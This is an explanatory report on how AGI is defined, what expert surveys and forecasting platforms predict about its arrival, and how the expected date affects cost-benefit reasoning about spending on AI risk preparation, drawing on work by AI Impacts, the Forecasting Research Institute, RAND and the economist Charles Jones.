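# How expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive affect willingness to prepare for its risks

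## What is meant by AGI, a timeline and risk preparation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several companies say they aim to build it. Many researchers and officials expect it to bring large benefits and serious risks, but they disagree about when it will arrive. The risks range from cyberattacks and engineered pathogens to AI systems that people can no longer control. Commentators often assume that people who expect AGI soon want more money and rules directed against these risks than people who expect it late. Testing this assumption requires careful definitions, because people who say "AGI by 2035" may be predicting different events, and people who want to "prepare" may want quite different things.

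### Definitions of AGI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition of AGI to a 1997 discussion of international security. It described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that industry or the military could use almost anywhere they would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition above is slightly less demanding, since it requires systems only to match humans, and only in intellectual work.

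Other definitions are based on ability. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and score systems on psychological tests adapted from those designed for people. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" sets several thresholds instead. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out, "Competent" requires the performance of the median skilled adult across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better performance than anybody's. A forecaster's date for AGI depends on which level they have in mind. The verdict on an existing system may also depend on it, because DeepMind's researchers described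 the requirements for a test but did not supply one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the framework for this omission.

Surveys use other definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them. Requiring "every" task is far more demanding than requiring "most". A parallel question about every occupation produced a median date decades later, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the commercial test that the Forecasting Research Institute uses for its expert panel. The system must be on sale, must beat the 90th-percentile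 professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system could have all the required skill for years without meeting that definition if the company that owned it kept it in-house or could not bring the cost down.

Commercial interests have also influenced how AGI is defined. Under an agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a test for it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this provision changed. Documents that the press reported in 2024 tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies assigned an independent expert panel to verify any declaration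 of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean AI that surpasses humans. Musser points out that level of ability is separate from breadth, since a pocket calculator is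 superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. People who care mainly about breadth can therefore say AGI has already arrived, while those who also require top-percentile skill may still be waiting for it.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Much of this variety arises because definitions refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three. The first is when a system first has a capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. The third is the start of social change, when the capability measurably affects productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between states.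 Some forecasters date only this third event, using the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electric power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

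In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that the arrival of the capability matters much. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do, and they expect companies and regulators to keep control of power however far capability advances. Their case is strong for jobs and economic growth, because firms reorganise slowly. It is weaker for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model is a worry from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Preparation for that kind of harm should be timed to the arrival of the capability, while labour policy can respond more to visible effects. Loss of control falls between the two, because it depends on how much freedom a company gives a system before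 outsiders have seen it.

In RAND exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

### A timeline is a distribution

Even when the definition of AGI is fixed, a person's timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates rather than a single year. It gives, for each year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is the year by which that chance reaches 50 per cent, and the quartiles are the years by which it reaches 25 and 75 per cent. For example, two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Henrik, might write down the following at the start of 2027.

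| AGI has arrived by the end of | Ruth | Henrik |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25% | 2% |
| 2036 | 40% | 10% |
| 2040 | 44% | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2055 | 60% | 75% |
| 2080 | 75% | 90% |
| 2100 | 80% | 95% |

Ruth and Henrik both have a median of 2045 for the arrival of AGI, but reporting only the medians would hide how much their forecasts differ. Ruth's quartiles are 2031 and 2080, while Henrik's are 2040 and 2055. Ruth sees a one in four chance that AGI will arrive in the next five years, and Henrik sees a one in fifty chance. If a "short timeline" means placing much of one's probability within about a decade, only Ruth has one.

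Ruth also leaves a 20 per cent chance that AGI does not come this century. If she is asked when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100, she has to exclude that 20 per cent and divide her remaining probabilities by 0.8. Her 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 50 per cent, so her conditional median is 2036, nine years earlier than her unconditional one, though she has not changed her mind. Henrik's median moves by less than a year because he has little doubt that AGI will come. The Forecasting Research Institute first asks its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree AGI exists, and then for the year in which that happens if it does. Quoting only the year makes a forecaster who doubts that AGI will come this century seem confident that it will.

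The wording of survey questions can contain other conditions that are easy to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so anyone who thinks a great war or a collapse in research is possible would give later dates without that instruction. They then asked each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always approaches 100 per cent eventually, so it can represent "perhaps never" only as a very late date. Averaging can also produce a figure that none of the forecasters believes, such as 13.5 per cent, the mean of Ruth's and Henrik's chances for 2031.

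### Kinds of preparation and their lead times

Risk preparation is spending or rules meant to reduce harm from advanced AI. These measures differ most in lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it ready.

| Preparation | What it involves | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on current models | Training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, restricting access | Weeks to a year |
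| Emergency plans | Settling who may act and how, then rehearsing it | Six months to two years |
| Testing bodies | Hiring specialists, gaining access to unreleased models, building tests | One to three years |
| Regulation | Drafting, passing and enforcing binding rules | Two to five years |
| Capacity to slow development | Halt procedures within a company; verified agreements between states | Months within a company; five years or more between states |
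| Foundational safety research | Methods with general guarantees, and people trained to find them | Five years or more, with no assurance of success |

These ranges are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements. Sarma and colleagues report that research programmes take years to mature, as does the legislative and administrative work needed to improve unemployment insurance or retraining, but they do not give a figure for each measure. They also concede that many preparations would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines.

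When people expect AGI to arrive can change which of these measures they choose without changing how much they prepare overall. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which work on protection against the most serious harms has to begin before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capability. They are highly uncertain about the date but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up mostly of measures that a developer can quickly add to its existing training methods. They pass over some approaches that might give firmer theoretical guarantees, partly because those may not be ready in time.

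### Three measures of willingness to invest

Willingness to invest is readiness to bear the cost of all this, and researchers can look for it in three places.

Stated support is the easiest measure to collect. Grace and colleagues, for instance, asked AI researchers whether society should give more priority to work on reducing AI's risks. Respondents can say yes without giving anything up or saying what should have less priority instead.

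Willingness-to-pay questions measure support for preparation in money. A survey might ask whether someone would accept $50 a year in extra tax to fund an AI testing agency, and vary the amount between respondents to see at what point support drops. The money is still hypothetical, but respondents at least have to weigh it against other uses.

Budgets and laws show what governments and companies have committed. They are the most concrete evidence but also the most difficult to interpret, because a legislature may want a measure and fail to pass it, or pass it for reasons largely unrelated to AGI. A country can have broad support for regulation and a modest willingness to pay for it, but no law. A finding that expecting AGI sooner increases support, willingness to pay or legislation is therefore only weak evidence about the other two.

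### Date, severity and tractability

How much a person would spend on preparation depends on when they expect AGI, how bad they think the outcome would be, and how much they think preparation would help. Surveys can measure these beliefs separately. One question reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Somebody who expects HLMI in 2030 can give the same answer as somebody who expects it in 2130.

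For a single measure the beliefs combine in a simple product:

expected benefit = *p* × *q* × *L* × *r*

A measure against AGI risk is worth taking if *p* × *q* × *r* × *L* exceeds its cost. Here *p* is the chance that AGI arrives after the measure is ready and within the period that matters, *q* is the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe.

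Dora and Felix, two more invented people, are deciding how to prepare at the start of 2027 and agree about everything except when AGI will arrive. Both put *q* at 10 per cent and *L* at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, so the expected loss if AGI arrives is $10 trillion. They can buy one or both of two measures, at $10 billion each. A research programme would take ten years and then remove 1 per cent of the expected loss, a benefit of $100 billion. Quick safeguards would be ready within months but would remove only 0.05 per cent, or $5 billion.

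Dora gives a 95 per cent chance to AGI arriving before 2037 and 5 per cent to a later date. She thinks the research programme will almost certainly come too late, so she values it at 5 per cent of $100 billion, or $5 billion, which is half its price. She also values the safeguards at no more than $5 billion, and she spends nothing. Felix gives only a 5 per cent chance to AGI before 2037, 80 per cent to AGI between then and 2100, and 15 per cent to no AGI this century. He values the research programme at $80 billion before any discounting of the future, so he buys it.

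Anyone who knew only when Dora and Felix expect AGI would probably have guessed the reverse. Small changes in their other beliefs would also change their decisions. If Dora thought the quick safeguards removed 1 per cent of the risk, they would be worth nearly $100 billion to her and she would buy them at once. If Felix lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from one in ten to one in a thousand, the programme would be worth $800 million to him and he would not buy it.

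The expected date of AGI raises two questions, which may have different answers. The first is how that date should affect how much people prepare, which preparations they choose and when they begin. The second is how it actually affects what the public, researchers and policymakers want and do.

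## What surveys and forecasts say about the date

Published dates for AGI span about 90 years. In a small poll in October 2026, roughly a fifth of researchers said AGI already existed. In a much larger survey three years earlier, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116. Differences in definitions and question wording explain part of the gap. The rest is real disagreement about how far present methods can go.

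### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost identical questions. It writes to everyone it can find who recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied.

A random subset of 1,714 of these respondents forecast when HLMI would arrive. Their combined forecast gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the summer of 2022, the 50 per cent date had been 2060. The parallel question about every occupation, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labour", went to 774 people, who gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2116, 48 years earlier than the 2022 forecast.

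AI Impacts published a newer wave of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the respondents had answered in December 2024. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents put an even chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and on full automation of labour by 2098.

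| Survey wave | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away at the time | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 was much larger than the change in forecasts for particular tasks. In both years AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. On average the researchers' dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so the dates had little room to move. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may also have changed the general mood, which would shift forecasts of a vague, distant event far more than forecasts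 of a definite, near one.

The wording of the question matters even more than the year of the survey. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and named the year when HLMI would reach each one. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues estimate such effects at 10 to 15 years, but the gap here is 17. Both groups' figures are still below the 37 years in the 2022 survey, so the shift towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than any of the dates.

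The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour is harder to explain. It was 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for full automation to deployment, because it requires adoption as well as capability. But this explanation conflicts with the question's instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They note that respondents to the automation question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such an occupation probably leads people to give a later date than they would if they were thinking about "tasks" in general.

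AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years. This third estimate is close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation.

The result also depends on how the answers are combined, so a date such as 2047 looks more exact than the answers behind it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and merging those curves both require judgement calls.

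Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied in 2023, and 10 per cent in 2024. The results could be misleading if people with unusual views were more willing to answer. The precautions listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* included payments, repeated reminders and an invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The biases AI Impacts could identify suggest, if anything, that the published date is a little late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

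Staff at AI companies may well have different views from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers. Laboratory researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to give their views weight. But they may also have joined a laboratory because they already expected AGI soon.

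### The expert panel of 2026

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

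The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it happens by the end of 2039, 50 per cent by the end of 2050 and 75 per cent by the end of 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying each of the experts' percentages by 0.8 removes the assumption. The chance of AGI is then roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

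The conversion is rough because it multiplies one group median by another. Suppose three panel members put the chance of AGI this century at 20, 80 and 95 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes this century, at 25, 5 and 90 per cent. The medians, 80 and 25 per cent, multiply to 20 per cent. But the members' own overall chances for 2039 are 5, 4 and 86 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent. Calculating the difference for the real panel would require its members' individual answers.

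Panellists were forecasting when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks other panellists will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. A footnote to the published results defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the main text requires only that it beat the 90th-percentile professional.

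Panellists also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. On average the experts gave level 9 a 24 per cent chance and level 10, the highest, 11 per cent. That makes a 35 per cent chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, against roughly 20 per cent for AGI by 2039. The 35 per cent is an average and the 20 per cent comes from medians, so a few very high answers could explain some of the difference. Another explanation is that many panellists think AI can transform society before it passes the panel's test for AGI. In that case, the AGI date would be the wrong deadline for preparation.

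Critics have found faults in some of the panel's other questions. In its first wave the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match. That share is different from a probability, because a forecaster who is certain that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 20 per cent, and so does one who sees a one in five chance of progress so fast that everybody will choose it. A contributor to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that the baseline scenario was very ambitious, perhaps more so than the panellists' own median forecast would have been. The 2026 AGI question avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, and it needs no ready-made scenarios.

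### Doubts about scaling, and nearer dates

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. The question was about the method and not the date, although commentators often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year.

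Some AI researchers evidently combine doubt about scaling with a short timeline for AGI. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent said it already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. These groups make up 66 per cent of respondents, and 52.4 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Because the two figures total more than 118 per cent, at least 18 per cent of respondents must have given both answers. The poll is far too small to show what AI researchers in general believe.

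Forecasting platforms have generally given earlier dates than the large surveys. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and update their forecasts as news comes in, the median forecast at the end of October 2022 was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus dates, once about 50 years away, had moved to within about five years of 2025, even for versions that require skill in robotics. At the start of 2026, they put the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models that extrapolate computing power, in the 2030s.

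Agreement between surveys, markets and models is stronger evidence than any one of them alone only if the methods are independent, and they are not entirely independent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, teams that argued for earlier dates cited the fact that other forecasts had recently moved earlier, as well as a well-known model of the computing power that transformative AI would need. A single influential argument can therefore shape several forecasts, which may then look like separate pieces of evidence.

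AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2030 as these forecasters' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition excludes physical work, which the AI Impacts definition includes. That difference cannot easily explain all of the 12 years between 2030 and the AI Impacts median of 2042, so the sample must matter too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track a worldview in which AI automates AI research and capabilities then surge. Such a survey naturally attracts people who take that worldview seriously.

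The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and in the autumn he named 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By then, OpenAI's president had declared that AGI was already here. Company leaders know about systems that outsiders have never used, but they also use such predictions to raise money and recruit staff. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. If he chose his dates partly for that reason, they are poor evidence of how much preparation is needed.

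Similar differences appeared in surveys from the early 2010s. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes several of the groups polled, including frequently cited AI authors, a Greek AI association and attendees of AGI conferences. The conference groups gave the earliest dates. This could mean that people who study AGI know more about it, or that people who expect it soon are more likely to study it. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

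### How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasters are well calibrated when events to which they gave a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities. Testing this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. AGI can arrive at most once under any given definition, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. If that year passes without HLMI, the result will not show whether 10 per cent was the right probability.

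A 1973 poll is now old enough to be partly checked. Most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, and by most definitions it had not arrived by 2023.

In later surveys, the expected date has stayed between about 2040 and 2060, so the time remaining has shrunk, contrary to the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median estimate of an even chance by 2040 to 2050, rising to nine in ten by 2075. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2060. The LEAP experts' conditional median in 2026 was 2050. This pattern would appear if AI had advanced roughly as fast as the experts of 2012 expected, but also if each new group of experts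 simply found the middle of the century a comfortable answer.

Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) analyses a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks. Participants forecast when there would be an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. By 2026, on a different definition, superforecasters were giving slightly earlier dates than experts.

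The tournament also showed how unstable such answers can be. Superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey a few months later, they gave only a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or has a comparable economic effect. Some of the drop reflects this tougher definition, but answers within the follow-up were also inconsistent. About 26 per cent of the superforecasters thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2070, while about 38 per cent agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain.

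Discussion during the tournament did not consistently reduce disagreement. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38 per cent, but among the nine AI specialists who answered, it rose by 35 per cent. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and Hadshar found little evidence that their advantage carries over to technical questions decades ahead.

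Short-range forecasts about AI can be checked against results, and experts have often underestimated progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the LEAP panel forecast results on a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that performance had already exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

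Something similar happened with forecasts of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was already more than four fifths of what the experts expected by December. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

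The people who answered AI Digest's survey for 2025 did better on benchmarks, where their median forecasts were about right. They underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. Their accuracy on benchmarks gives some reason to take their date of 2030 more seriously, but the survey tested their forecasts over one year, and 2030 is several years further out. Their overestimate of AI's prominence suggests that people who expect AGI soon may also expect the public to notice sooner than it does.

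### Why the figures age, and what fast progress can prove

A survey records what people thought when they answered it. The 2023 answers to AI Impacts were published in a journal two years later, and the 2024 answers were published after 21 months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the median from the latest large expert survey, although the answers behind a newer median of 2042 were already more than a year old. Those newer answers predate DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, all released in 2025. The LEAP forecasts of May 2026 are more recent but predate GPT-6 Astra.

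Past revisions have been too irregular to justify correcting an old survey by moving its date a few years closer. The AI Impacts date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next wave. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small enough for this to be chance.

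Fast progress should still change people's minds to some extent. How far depends on how surprising it would have been under the alternatives. Suppose Anjali gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that present methods lead directly to AGI by the early 2030s, and 70 per cent to the view that they stall and AGI must wait for a new idea. She thinks the rapid gains of 2026 had a 90 per cent chance of happening on the first view and a 60 per cent chance on the second. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the first view should rise to

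(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

She has a reason to prepare sooner, but she still thinks the second view is more likely. If she expected better programming scores under either view, they will not change her estimate much further, but progress on the abilities she thinks are missing would. Hassabis named some possible missing abilities in April 2026, including learning continuously from new experience and keeping track of information over long tasks.

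Extrapolating a trend has a related weakness, since the forecaster has to know what level of performance would amount to AGI. Suppose AGI requires systems that can complete a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, at 80 per cent success. That is 5.7 doublings from the 3.1-hour horizon of May 2026. The horizon would reach that level in spring 2028 if it doubles every four months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every eight. If AGI instead requires a year of work, about 2,000 hours, the dates become mid-2029 and summer 2032. All four dates are compatible with rapid progress in 2026. They also assume that success on METR's software tasks carries over to law, management and all other desk work, which the trend cannot show.

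Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models under the direction and review of human researchers, think that trends in computing power, capital investment and scaling laws have real predictive value. Hardware economics governs computing power, investors put in their own money, and scaling laws describe how performance has improved with more computing power and data. They trust benchmarks less, because leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and test questions can leak into companies' training data. But even the better signals mostly help to predict how much computing power companies will have and how well their next models will score, and none of them shows how much computing power AGI requires.

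AI abilities also do not always improve smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that general-purpose models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and do not yet know whether better methods could forecast them. Artificial general intelligence could therefore arrive earlier or later than a steady trend suggests.

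In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which evidence would reduce disagreement among forecasters. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029, so that two years brought as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. When the forecasters were asked to assume that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent, closing most of the gap between the two groups. Strong results on day-long tasks would have had little effect, because many of the forecasters already expected them.

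Disagreement about the consequences was far more persistent. Experts gave each of four extreme events, including unprecedented swings in world energy use and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, a median probability of more than 18 per cent, while superforecasters put each below 0.5 per cent. Asking both groups to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The figures are uncertain because there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that two people could agree on how fast AI will advance and still differ by a factor of more than 30 in their estimates of the danger.

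## How the date bears on how much to spend

A gap that wide matters for budgets because the same protection is worth about thirty times as much to someone who thinks the danger is thirty times larger. The date affects budgets less directly. If AGI is near, a society has fewer years to spread the cost of preparing over, so the yearly cost rises. The spending also has less time to take effect, which can make some of it pointless.

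In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis to estimate the right amount. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and, in his main results, values only the lives of people already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that governments can justify spending far more to guard against catastrophes without giving any weight to distant generations.

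### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

American agencies that write safety rules value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, a figure that reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per head of about $85,000. Jones assumes that the danger falls within the next two decades and concludes that spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. Repeating his calculation for other dates shows how the date alone affects the amount worth spending.

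| Years until the danger | Payment per person per year | Share of GDP | Share of GDP, discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20,000 | 23.5% | 22.2% |
| 10 | $10,000 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| 20 | $5,000 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 40 | $2,500 | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Without discounting, the total is $100,000 in every row, so halving the time doubles the annual payment. Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit of $100,000 in 40 years is worth about $31,000 today. The later payments are discounted too, which partly offsets this, but the justified annual payment still falls from $2,500 to about $1,300. Over five years, discounting makes little difference to the payment.

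All of these figures are ceilings, because they assume that the money removes the whole risk.

Jones supports them with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP while limiting a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. But the 4 per cent was lost output, much of it from people staying at home, and no legislature considered it as a budget. Jones himself says there is little sense that it was the right amount. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government buying vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that pays to prevent human extinction protects everybody, including countries that pay nothing. Although the pandemic is good evidence that societies will bear a heavy loss to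 limit a danger they can see, it is poor evidence of how much they should spend on research into one they can't.

### How the date enters Jones's model

Jones's full model adds the question of how well the money works. Suppose a society spends *G* years' worth of GDP in total on reducing the risk. The risk that remains is

*d* × [1 − *f* + *f* × (1 − *e*)^*G*]

where *d* is the risk with no spending, *f* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and *e* is the fraction of that removable share that one full year of GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline has *d* at 1 per cent and both *f* and *e* at one half. Spending an entire year's GDP would then reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and even unlimited spending could not get it below 0.5 per cent.

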